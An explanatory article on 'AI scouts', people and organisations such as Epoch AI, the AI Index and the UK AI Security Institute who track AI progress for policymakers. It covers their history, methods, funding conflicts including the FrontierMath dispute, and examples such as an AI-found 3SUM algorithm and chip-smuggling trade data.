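# AI scouts: people who track AI progress and report it to decision-makers

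## What an AI scout does and how the role arose

An AI scout is a person or team that tracks progress in artificial intelligence (AI) across many fields and reports it to decision-makers. These are people with the power to act on the information, such as legislators, ministers, officials and regulators. Scouts work in research nonprofits, government institutes, universities and newsletters, and few use the title.

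An AI scout watches many fields at once, judges what a change in one of them means, and tells someone who can act on it. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argues that governments should track AI, using a case in which AI tools for attacking computer systems improve much faster than AI tools for defending them. A specialist who follows only one of the two fields would miss the gap. A scout who sees it still has to judge whether it matters, since it may close by itself or concern attacks that nobody would bother to carry out. If it does matter, the scout has to tell an official with a budget for defence, because the judgement has no effect until it reaches someone who can act on it.

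The term "AI scout" is used loosely and has a second meaning. *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of *The Last Invention*, a podcast series on the race to build advanced AI, used it for a camp in the debate over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This camp holds that humanity can and perhaps should build superintelligence, but that everyone has to start preparing for it now. Its two representatives in the episode were Liv Boeree, a poker champion with a background in astrophysics, and the philosopher William MacAskill. Longview, the company behind the podcast, had presented the case of the "AI doomers" a week earlier and published "Accelerate or Die" a week later, so the podcast's scouts fall somewhere in the middle of the debate. People who track AI progress for a living need not share this camp's view. The staff of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects and analyses data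 on AI, are split over whether advancing AI will benefit society at all.

### Basic concepts

A capability is something that a test or real use has shown an AI system can do, such as recognising a particular person's voice in a recording. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it was released in March 2023, but it stopped being one as stronger models appeared.

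Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ImageNet, for instance, is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a system's score is the share it labels correctly. Without shared measures, researchers can't compare systems properly. In Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), an interview with three creators of a yearly data report called the AI Index, Jack Clark compared the state of AI measurement to a car industry in which one firm rates its engines in "foxpower" and another in "flypower". A benchmark becomes saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks from 2019, was close to saturation by early 2021, when the best systems passed the human reference score.

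Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems, such as the thousands of specialised chips that a developer may run for months to train a single model. It interests scouts because developers use it before there are results to see. Whittlestone and Clark point out that the amount of compute used to develop a language model directly affects its potential for benefit and harm, so a government that knows who is using a great deal of compute can tell early who is likely to release a highly capable system.

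The last pair of terms is measurement and monitoring. Measurement, as Whittlestone and Clark use the term, means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. Monitoring means repeating the same measurements over time to show changes. Their main example is facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial computer vision systems from IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and two other companies and found that performance varied with a person's gender and skin type. IBM updated its systems in response. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and again found significant disparities between demographic groups. Both were measurements, and neither could show whether the systems on sale two years later were better or worse. A government would know if it ran the same test on every new version.

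### The problem that the role answers

According to Epoch AI, a few individuals who work closely with AI hold most of the information about it by default, while policymakers, journalists and researchers outside the AI companies have only a "limited and delayed view". Governments therefore tend to learn of a capability when it is already on the market. Whittlestone and Clark cite the rapid spread of facial recognition, chiefly through private firms such as Clearview AI, and of deepfakes, which are convincing AI-made alterations of video. Neither should have been a surprise, because the underlying techniques had been in research and development for well over a decade and anyone could have followed the published scores.

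Instead, governments mostly convened experts when a question came up. Whittlestone and Clark call this "too ad-hoc and slow". They accept that an improvised meeting is sometimes the best option, especially when very little is known or several rapid changes have just occurred. But they object that a government has to know there is something to discuss before it can call the meeting, and it often finds this out only by watching continuously. This seems right, and it is the best reason for treating scouting as a standing job.

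Even a government that does ask may get a slanted answer. Ray Perrault of the research institute SRI International, another of the AI Index's creators, told Stanford HAI that people who want more public funding have an incentive to present numbers showing that a country underinvests in AI, while others may pick numbers that show heavy spending and great impact. Both sets can be accurate because the boundary of the field is unclear, which is why someone without a stake in the answer has to decide what to count. For example, AI is a fairly small share of a self-driving car's total cost, so an analyst who counts the whole investment as AI spending will get a very different total from one who counts only the software.

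Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in 2021 that governments build this capacity themselves. They argued that the information needed already exists, since AI researchers publish many papers, benchmark scores and code, mostly openly. A government team would gather this material and track both the capabilities and effects of systems already in use and the progress of research towards new ones. Universities and companies could do part of the work under contract, but the government would set the objectives and keep the core data and tools. Whittlestone and Clark argued that doing the work within government would produce results better suited to policy, give the state people able to analyse advanced technology, and let it apply the same tools to new questions without depending on outsiders.

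Whittlestone and Clark write that a "natural failure mode" for their plan would be a measurement body that does not quite connect to the right parts of government or produce the information needed for a specific decision. To avoid this, they propose starting small, with pilot projects that a particular department has already said it needs.

The paper also made three predictions about what would follow if governments did not act:

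- Private interests would exploit the lack of monitoring to release AI technology that harms third parties, and governments would have no tools to deal with it.
- The gap in knowledge between governments and companies would widen, so that new systems would take policymakers by surprise and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".
- Others would fill the gap, most likely bodies with private-sector funding, whose measurements would serve narrow commercial interests more than civic ones.

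These predictions were about what would happen if governments did nothing. Some governments have acted, so events since 2021 cannot cleanly settle them. On the third prediction, outsiders did step in, but they include universities and nonprofits with philanthropic money, a better outcome than the paper expected. The fear behind the second has, if anything, grown. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark expressly did not ask for governments to see more of a company's systems than an ordinary customer could. *The Closing Window* goes further, calling for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and for legal protection for employees who raise the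 alarm.

### Early assessments and their effect on funding

Decision-makers received reports on the state of AI long before anyone spoke of scouts. The best-known early case concerns machine translation, the attempt to have computers translate text without human help. The US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had funded this research for about a decade when they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

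ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that no computer had yet turned ordinary scientific writing into useful English without a human editor, and the committee saw no sign that one soon would. In a reading test the committee drew on, people working from English versions of Russian physics documents were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower with raw machine output than with a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. ALPAC also asked whether machine translation was needed. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The committee concluded that work on machine translation should continue "in the name of science", but that no foreseeable practical gain could justify it.

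According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for some twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that the whole idea was hopeless. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, could find only a few American institutions still working on machine translation. A letter of July 1966, printed at the front of the report, shows that the academy feared the text, "read in isolation", might end support for computational linguistics, the wider study of language with computers. Pierce therefore wrote a separate statement that recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on that research.

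Hutchins thinks the report's impact can be exaggerated, since several projects had closed before it appeared and the one at the University of Texas continued until 1975. He agrees with the committee that the translations were poor, but objects to its method and scope. ALPAC compared the output of general-purpose systems, some of them still experimental, with that of a 1954 demonstration built to handle a small set of chosen sentences, and treated the difference as a sign of failure. It also considered only the US government's need to read Russian, and so ignored what commerce and industry might want. As a result, many readers took a sound finding about the technology of the day as a judgment on its future.

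Britain had a similar case a few years later. The Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the group at Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, turned to James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the purpose was to help the council decide on requests for support. Lighthill had no background in AI, which the council regarded as a guarantee of an unbiased view.

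In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, Lighthill described his survey as a "highly personal view" formed in two months of reading and correspondence. He divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read handwriting, and category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. He found respectable progress in both, though less than people had hoped for. Category B was the building of robots that imitate human abilities, and he saw little progress in it and no good reason for the work. Category B was supposed to connect the other two, so its weakness counted against the idea of AI as a single field. Lighthill declined to write a summary because he thought such a report was valuable only to those who read all of it.

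Funding for basic AI research in Britain then "dried up quickly" (Bushell 2025, *Brain boxes*). A later note to the Lighthill volume describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade, until a meeting in 1982 led to a new national programme. The report may not have been fully independent. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, worked through Lighthill's papers and found that the council had given him a "preliminary steer". Agar also traces Lighthill's criticisms to his lifelong conviction that the best research is tightly coupled to practical problems. The council printed replies from AI researchers alongside the survey, including a long objection by Donald Michie of Edinburgh, but they do not seem to have changed the outcome.

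ALPAC and Lighthill each measured progress in one area of research, once, for the bodies that funded it. Neither monitored the area afterward, so if machine translation or robotics had begun to improve two years later, nobody would have had the task of telling the funders.

The US Office of Technology Assessment came closer to the present role. Congress created it in 1972 as a permanent source of advice on technology for congressional committees, and a board with equal numbers from both parties and both chambers oversaw it. It covered many technologies, including AI, which was the subject of a case study in a 1985 report on information technology research. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, so it had no such body of its own when AI progress sped up in the 2010s.

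### The modern bodies

The present line of AI scouts began with Import AI, a newsletter Clark started in 2016 as a regular digest of AI research and what it might mean for policy. He also helped create Stanford University's AI Index, which published its first report in 2017 and tracks the field through a yearly compilation of data.

Epoch AI began in 2022 as an effort to organise data on AI models. Its most cited paper traces the growth of the compute used to train them. The founders had noticed how little public analysis of such trends existed.

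In 2023 the British government set up the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is the closest of these bodies to what Whittlestone and Clark had proposed, because its technical staff work inside the government and test frontier models for it.

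## How scouts differ from researchers and journalists, and who pays them

Researchers, journalists and AI scouts often start from the same paper or test result, but they have different goals, which explain most of the other differences between them. A researcher wants to know whether a claim is true and why. A journalist wants to know what happened and why readers would care. An AI scout wants to know how the result changes the overall picture of AI and whether a decision-maker should act differently because of it.

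| | Researcher | Journalist | AI scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is it true, and why? | What happened, and why would readers care? | What has changed, and who needs to know? |
| Breadth | One subfield | Any field, one story at a time | Many fields, all the time |
| Output | Papers, proofs, code | Articles | Briefings, datasets, charts, newsletters |
| Deadline | Months or years | Hours or days | Hours for a query, months for a report |
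| Check on errors | Peer review, replication, proof checkers | Editors, complaints, corrections | Public data, critical readers, later events |
| Reward | New results and credit for them | Readers and exclusives | Use by decision-makers, trust, further funding |

Scouts' errors are less likely to be caught than those of researchers or journalists. A theorist who publishes a false proof can expect a colleague to find the gap, and a reporter who misquotes someone will hear from that person. If a scout tells a minister in a private briefing that some capability is two years away, nobody outside the room can object, and two years must pass before anyone knows whether the forecast was right. Epoch AI prefers work it can publish, but according to *Funders*, its page on donors and clients, it makes exceptions when advising governments on sensitive topics.

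Scouts, researchers and journalists have different incentives to be accurate. *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, discusses the complaint that the press oversells results in theoretical computer science. A science writer had once told Fortnow that scientists always want an article to be technically correct, but that he wrote for readers who want to be excited by science. Fortnow sided with the writer, arguing that everyone benefits if a slightly inaccurate story gets the public interested. A scout can't accept such inaccuracies, because an official may spend money based on them.

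The roles overlap. Epoch AI published 14 reports and papers in 2025, along with 40 newsletter issues and five podcast episodes (Epoch AI, 2026). Its press office aims to answer journalists within a few hours, and *For press* lists subjects from chip production to the labour market. Researchers also act as scouts when their own field moves fast. On the night of 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, some of them in theoretical computer science. By the next day, Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, had picked out three of the most important results for his field and used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to build a web page for browsing the others. He added that OpenAI's AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems the company gave it, and that no result brought P versus NP, the field's most famous question, closer to an answer. This was a scout's work, except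 that his audience was largely other theorists.

### Gatekeepers, interactional experts and honest brokers

Scholars had described people in this middle position long before anyone tracked AI for a living. In the 1960s Thomas Allen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began recording who talked to whom in research and development laboratories. He reported in *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977) that most engineers read little of the research literature and got their outside news from a few colleagues, whom he called technological gatekeepers. Without being appointed to the role, gatekeepers read far more than the others, knew more people elsewhere, and passed on what they learned in terms the laboratory used.

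An AI scout does the same work of reading, asking around and translating. But Allen also found that teams which leaned on outside consultants tended to do worse than teams which asked their own colleagues, because, he argued, outsiders did not know how the organisation framed its problems. Most AI scouts are outsiders to the governments they inform, so the finding should worry them. The staff of Britain's AI Security Institute come closer to Allen's gatekeepers because they work inside the state, but even they lack the gatekeepers' audience of fellow engineers, who could try out a tip and soon learn whether it worked.

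The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans asked how much an intermediary has to know about a field. *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field as its practitioners do without being able to contribute to it. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners. Collins, who had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, tested his own in 2006. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the field, and nine other physicists in it read both sets of answers without names. Seven could not tell who was who, and two took Collins for the physicist.

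Collins and Evans call knowledge gained only from reading papers "primary source knowledge", and they rank it below interactional expertise, which comes from immersion among specialists. A reader who never talks to specialists can't tell which papers they take seriously and which they ignore. By this standard, no one person can judge progress in mathematics, biology and robotics together, because immersion in any one field takes years. A scout who covers all three alone has only primary source knowledge of most of what they report.

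How much a scout needs specialists depends on the field. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can settle whether a result is correct, so the scout needs specialists mainly to learn whether it is important. In biology, checking a result may take months of laboratory work. A video of a robot folding laundry means little until a robotics specialist has asked how many attempts failed and whether the robot had been trained in that room.

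von Hippel (2026), in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, described the difficulty from his own experience as a physicist who became a science writer. On AI he mostly had to trust the experts, and well-informed experts told him opposite things. Some expected superintelligence within a few years, while others thought that language models were close to a ceiling. He therefore set AI companies a problem from his old subfield, one that seemed out of reach because of the computation it needed and not because anyone lacked the idea. Claude solved it about a month later. It was a sensible test, since von Hippel had attempted something similar and could judge the difficulty for himself. It was also a single test in theoretical physics, and his account of it appeared as a guest post on Anthropic's website.

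Scouting organisations deal with this problem by hiring specialists and consulting outside ones. Epoch AI held a symposium where a panel of experts tested and approved the problems for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. The scouts' own expertise is closer to what Collins and Evans call referred expertise, experience of one field that helps a person judge another. Someone who has seen a mathematics score rise because the answers had leaked into a model's training data will know to ask about leaks in a biology test. A scout can therefore judge how good the evidence is in many fields, but will usually need help to judge what it means in each.

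In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the science policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished advisers by what they do with their knowledge. An issue advocate tries to narrow a decision-maker's choices, ideally to one, while an honest broker tries to widen or at least clarify them by setting out the options and what is known about each. A science arbiter answers factual questions without discussing the options. Pielke warned against "stealth issue advocacy", in which a person argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science.

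Many scouts are science arbiters, though they may like to see themselves as honest brokers. Epoch does not lobby or recommend policies, but it comes close to brokering when it estimates how many developers a compute-based rule would affect and points out that the threshold has to rise if the rule is to stay narrow. Whittlestone and Clark were openly issue advocates when they urged governments to monitor AI. Neutrality about policy seems to earn trust. Abigail Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch that all camps in Washington's federal policy circles trust it, although Epoch chose which of its readers' comments to print.

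Pielke's scheme leaves out one way a scout can steer a decision without recommending anything, which is by choosing what to measure. An organisation that publishes a new chart of computing power every week, but never counts the people harmed by automated decisions, suggests to officials what they should worry about.

### A worked example: 3SUM and shortest paths

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two assumptions that had long supported a branch of theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of *n* whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, so doubling the list quadruples the time. All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, asks for the shortest distance between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook methods take about *n*³ steps. According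 to the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, no method could lower these exponents by any fixed amount, however small. The new algorithms lower the 3SUM exponent to 1.9992 and the APSP exponent to 2.9995.

The refutation surprised theorists. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) printed a draft from two years earlier that called both hypotheses widely believed. Its reasons were thin. Many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, and the writer thought none existed. A dated statement like this is useful to a scout because it records what specialists expected before they knew the outcome.

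The discovery began when an Anthropic employee used an internal research model to work on open problems in the theory of cryptography. The employee asked the model to check and improve some constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard. Instead, the model found a fast algorithm for that problem. The session ran to 16 million tokens (word fragments) without human input. In September, Anthropic showed the algorithm to Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation.

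The method depends on links that theorists had worked out between problems over many years. They had shown that a fast algorithm for a certain problem about triangles in networks would also give fast algorithms for 3SUM and APSP. Most took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard, but the links can also be used to build algorithms. The new algorithm solves a version of the triangle problem in which the points fall into three groups, one much smaller than the other two. The links then turn this into faster algorithms for 3SUM and APSP.

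Solving the lopsided version means computing only some entries of the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. In 1982, Don Coppersmith published a fast way to compute all the entries, using a calculation that branches repeatedly. The new algorithm skips every branch that doesn't contribute to a wanted entry. Because many of the wanted entries share branches, the total work stays below the *n*² steps needed just to write down the full result.

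As researchers do with a new result, Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified the argument, replaced one of the model's steps with published ones, extended the method and used it to refute three further conjectures. Anthropic had a model confirm the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. Six weeks later, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different algorithm for 3SUM that avoids multiplying tables and takes about five pages to explain.

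A headline writer would probably write something like "AI cracks decades-old problem and makes computers faster". Real headlines about a related result were less restrained. Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic announced on the same day that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how fast any computer can solve certain logic puzzles. 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), on a Chinese news portal, declared that the sky had fallen in computer science and called the hypothesis a "conjecture of the century". The article explained the hypothesis clearly enough, by comparing it to a combination lock with many switches. But it relied partly on Claude, Anthropic's own model, to judge the result's importance, and Claude rated it worthy of a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. A scout would have asked a theorist who worked for neither company.

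The 3SUM headline is wrong about faster computers. If the old and new methods took the same time per step, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would save less than 2 percent of the work on a list of a billion numbers. To save half, the list would have to be longer than a 1 followed by 376 zeros. But the new method takes far more time per step, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams call its hidden constants "enormous", so it would be slower than the old one on any list that a computer could store. They expect better exponents, but describe the algorithms as potentially impractical in their current form.

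The result is, however, strong evidence of AI's ability to do research. The problems were famous, able people had worked on them for decades, the model had no help during the session, and the proof has passed a mechanical check. A scout could tell a minister this in three sentences: "An AI model working alone has solved a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades. More such results are likely in fields where a computer can check the answer. This result will not make any software run faster."

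The longer version of the briefing should include two qualifications. The first is that one successful session does not give a success rate. The closest figure from that month is Fortnow's, under 10 percent, but it concerns another company's model and other problems. The second is that specialists had already come close. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried similar approaches with different algebraic identities and failed. Vassilevska Williams afterwards gave two of Anthropic's public models her group's unpublished notes from 2023, along with the older papers they needed, and both models reached the core of the result in about an hour. Without the notes, both failed in all three attempts. So the internal model had done alone what the public models could do only with an expert's hint. A minister should also hear that the public models succeeded with the notes, because anyone can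 buy those models and many experts have unfinished notes.

### Who pays Epoch AI

Alman and Vassilevska Williams disclosed the confidentiality agreement and the offer of compensation in the paper. Scouts should be as open with their readers, because they give most of their work away and someone else has to pay for it.

Epoch AI raised $10.3 million from donors and clients in 2025 and spent $5 million. It had 21 full-time staff and took on 13 commissioned projects and consultations. OpenAI paid for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Google DeepMind paid for an evaluation of its Gemini Deep Think model, for joint research on how to combine scores from different benchmarks, and for a report on how far AI could grow by 2030. xAI commissioned an evaluation of its Grok 4 model. Epoch also advised the UK AI Security Institute, the European Union's AI Office and two investment firms.

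It is hard to tell how much Epoch AI depends on these companies, because it lists its clients by name, year and type of work but not how much they paid. Donation amounts are public, and they show that Epoch depends on Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch about $47.8 million between June 2022 and October 2026, roughly 96 percent of all the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. It also uses Epoch's reports when it plans its own AI grants.

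Epoch says in its defence that it chooses its work by published rules. Before it accepts a contract, it asks whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes, whether the results can be public, and whether the client makes decisions that affect the course of AI. It charges at least as much as industry consultants do, to avoid subsidising its clients, and puts any profit into public research.

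Epoch's report on 2030 concluded that the likely obstacles to further growth, such as shortages of electricity and data, could probably be overcome. Google DeepMind, which paid for the report, had reason to welcome this conclusion. Epoch also holds shares in chip and AI companies, which would tend to gain if investors believed the report. These interests don't make the conclusion wrong, and Epoch publishes much of the data a critic would need to dispute it. Epoch defends the shares as part of a diversified portfolio that would bring in more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. But many newspapers forbid reporters to own shares in companies they cover, and it is not obvious why scouts should follow a looser rule.

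### The FrontierMath dispute

The most serious challenge to Epoch's independence came from its FrontierMath benchmark, which OpenAI funded. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them unpublished so that developers can't train models on them. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2 percent of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI presented a new model, o3, which scored just over 25 percent. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's funding became public after that presentation.

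In a version of the FrontierMath paper dated the same day as the o3 announcement, Epoch had thanked OpenAI for its support, but many of the people who wrote the problems did not know about that support. An Epoch contractor complained about this in January 2025 in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. According to The Decoder, more than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work. Some might well have refused to write problems for an AI developer.

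Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing who was paying, that OpenAI could see much of the material, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had no access to a separate holdout set, a group of problems kept back so that Epoch could check scores independently. According to a timeline of the affair by bruce, an Effective Altruism Forum user, the project's lead then pointed out that the holdout set did not exist yet.

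Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, but for a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing, it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model on FrontierMath and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

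The account also corrected the impression left by Besiroglu's reply. Epoch had needed permission to name OpenAI in public, but the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The contract therefore does not explain why so many mathematicians were unaware that any AI company was involved.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI used its access to raise the score, and Besiroglu said the company had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it. Other developers could not do this, so the comparison between companies was unfair even if OpenAI kept its word.

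The best evidence in Epoch's favour came in April 2025, when it tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had put on sale and published a score of about 10 percent. The score is not directly comparable with December's, because the model, computing power and problem set all differed, but a contractor anxious to please its client would have had good reason not to publish it.

Epoch AI now discloses on its FrontierMath results page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Epoch also became an independent nonprofit with its own board in early 2025, and began to publish its funders, clients and conflicts of interest. A newer benchmark consists of unsolved math problems whose solutions a computer can check, so there are no answers for a sponsor to see in advance. OpenAI remains a client, and one of its projects in 2026 concerned the software that checks the solutions.

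### Corporate supporters, career moves and fellows in Congress

Other scouts have similar ties. The AI Index has named Google and OpenAI among the supporting partners of its yearly report, which compares both companies' products with those of their rivals. In its defence, it has several supporters, belongs to a university, and publishes the data behind its charts. Its data also overlap with Epoch's. Epoch has done paid work for the AI Index, including a joint study of what AI models cost to develop, and a researcher at Stanford told Epoch that his colleagues at the Index use Epoch's material extensively. A figure that a decision-maker finds in both places may therefore come from a single source.

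Jack Clark was a technology reporter, most recently at Bloomberg, before he joined OpenAI in 2016. He left to co-found Anthropic in 2021 and kept writing his newsletter, *Import AI*. Its readers therefore get their summary of AI research from an executive of a company that competes with many of the labs he covers. Clark is open about his job, and he links to the papers so that readers can check what he writes about them. Someone in his position may also recognize important results sooner than an outsider would. But he can't publish what Anthropic keeps confidential, and readers have no way to tell when he has left something out.

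People move in the other direction too. In 2025 Besiroglu and three other employees left Epoch to found Mechanize, a start-up that produces data for training AI to do people's jobs. Some of Epoch's followers were dismayed that experts who had worked on public understanding of AI would now help speed up its development. Epoch regards such departures as natural in an organisation whose staff disagree about AI. Its record gives this some support, since another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had already left to set up Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

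The fiercest argument over funding was about advisers inside Congress. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms, such as discrimination, to speculative catastrophes. They also suspected the resulting rules, such as licences for powerful models, would protect the leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provided most of its money, had invested in Anthropic.

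Horizon and its funder replied that Horizon chose the fellows independently and did not tell them what to advocate. The arrangement also had a precedent. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, many of them on stipends from scientific societies, because Congress has few technical experts of its own. Horizon's reply is a good answer to the charge that a donor was giving orders, but a weaker answer to the worry that the programme may mostly attract people who already share its funder's concerns. Such people's advice can be sincere and still lean in one direction. The same donor has also provided most of Epoch's money, so a legislator could hear from a fellow and read a scout's report without realising that both depended on the same donor.

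## What scouts watch and what they cannot see

Scouts get most of their evidence from public traces left by AI companies and their customers, such as orders for chips and acknowledgements in scientific papers. Evidence about inputs usually arrives first, but it reveals little about what AI can do. Decision-makers care most about AI's effects, and evidence about those tends to arrive last.

### Chips, data centres and spending

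A developer needs chips and a data centre before it can train a model, so a scout who follows construction can predict a large increase in compute many months ahead. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate data centres' power capacity and building schedules. Its figures on chip sales come later because chipmakers publish accounts only every three months. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

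None of this shows what the owners do with the chips. A satellite image looks the same whether a site trains new models or answers customers' questions. Even a perfect count of the chips would leave a wide range of possible effects. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at once if the agents use frontier models, and almost 2 billion if they use cheap ones.

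Financial figures come from company accounts, funding announcements and the press, and are easy to misread as a measure of capability. According to Stewart, six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but several of the six let anyone download and run their models for free, so their revenue understates what they can build. Spending inside a company is even harder to interpret. Epoch found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month, but it valued that use at the prices customers pay rather than at OpenAI's own costs.

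### Chips reaching China through Malaysia

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers try to leave no record. Trade statistics can sometimes expose them, because the exporting and importing countries each record a shipment. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares the two records. From April 2024 to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China.

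The gap is $3.2 billion. The servers in China's records cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, which Epoch regards as the price of AI servers. At those prices, the gap is about 21,000 to 40,000 servers.

Smuggling would produce this pattern. A smuggler has good reason to hide a server's destination when it leaves Malaysia, because American investigators might see the record, and much less reason to hide its arrival in China. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes one method. In October 2026, customs officers at Malaysia's main airport found 30 servers with advanced AI chips that the shippers had declared as electric components. If the shipment had left, Malaysia's statistics would have shown no servers. The officers said only that the shipment was bound for "another Asian country".

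But a gap can arise lawfully. China records imports by the country that made the goods, while an exporting country records where it believes they are going. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Singapore who sells it on to China, China counts an import from Malaysia and Malaysia counts an export to Singapore. This is a better explanation than freight and insurance. Importing countries usually add both to the value of goods, but they would have to cost five times as much as the servers to explain a difference this large.

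The price doesn't show which chips were inside, either. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, designed its H20 chip to comply with the American rules, and the US government required no special licence for it until April 2025, as Epoch AI explains in an earlier report on smuggling. So an expensive AI server could have been legal in China for roughly the first twelve of the fifteen months.

Other evidence makes smuggling on this scale believable. US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of Epoch's gap, but C4ADS counted only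 individual shipments it could identify, and most smugglers presumably avoid leaving that much evidence.

A scout could reasonably tell a minister that many restricted chips have probably reached China through Malaysia. The $3 billion figure is less certain, because it is too high if much of the trade was lawful and too low if smugglers also lied to Chinese customs. Epoch writes that the data do "not prove diversion". Proving it would take shipping papers, serial numbers or an inspection of the machines.

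Even a full account of smuggled chips would miss some of the compute that Chinese developers use. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) summarises a report that engineers carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia and rented servers there. The engineers used the chips without moving them across a border, so trade statistics could not have shown this use.

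### Models and test results

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes test scores the same day, and independent testers add theirs over the following days and weeks. No other evidence about capabilities arrives as quickly. However, companies choose which scores to announce, and a model can score well and still do ordinary work poorly. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two leading models on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

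A release date is also a poor guide to when a capability first existed, because the developer's staff may have been using the model for months before then.

### Use by people and firms

Polls are the simplest source on who uses AI, and they can give a scout a rough answer to a new question within weeks. For example, the polling firm Ipsos questioned 2,021 US adults for Epoch over three days in March 2026. But polls depend on what people remember and admit, and many people use AI without noticing it, for instance inside a search engine.

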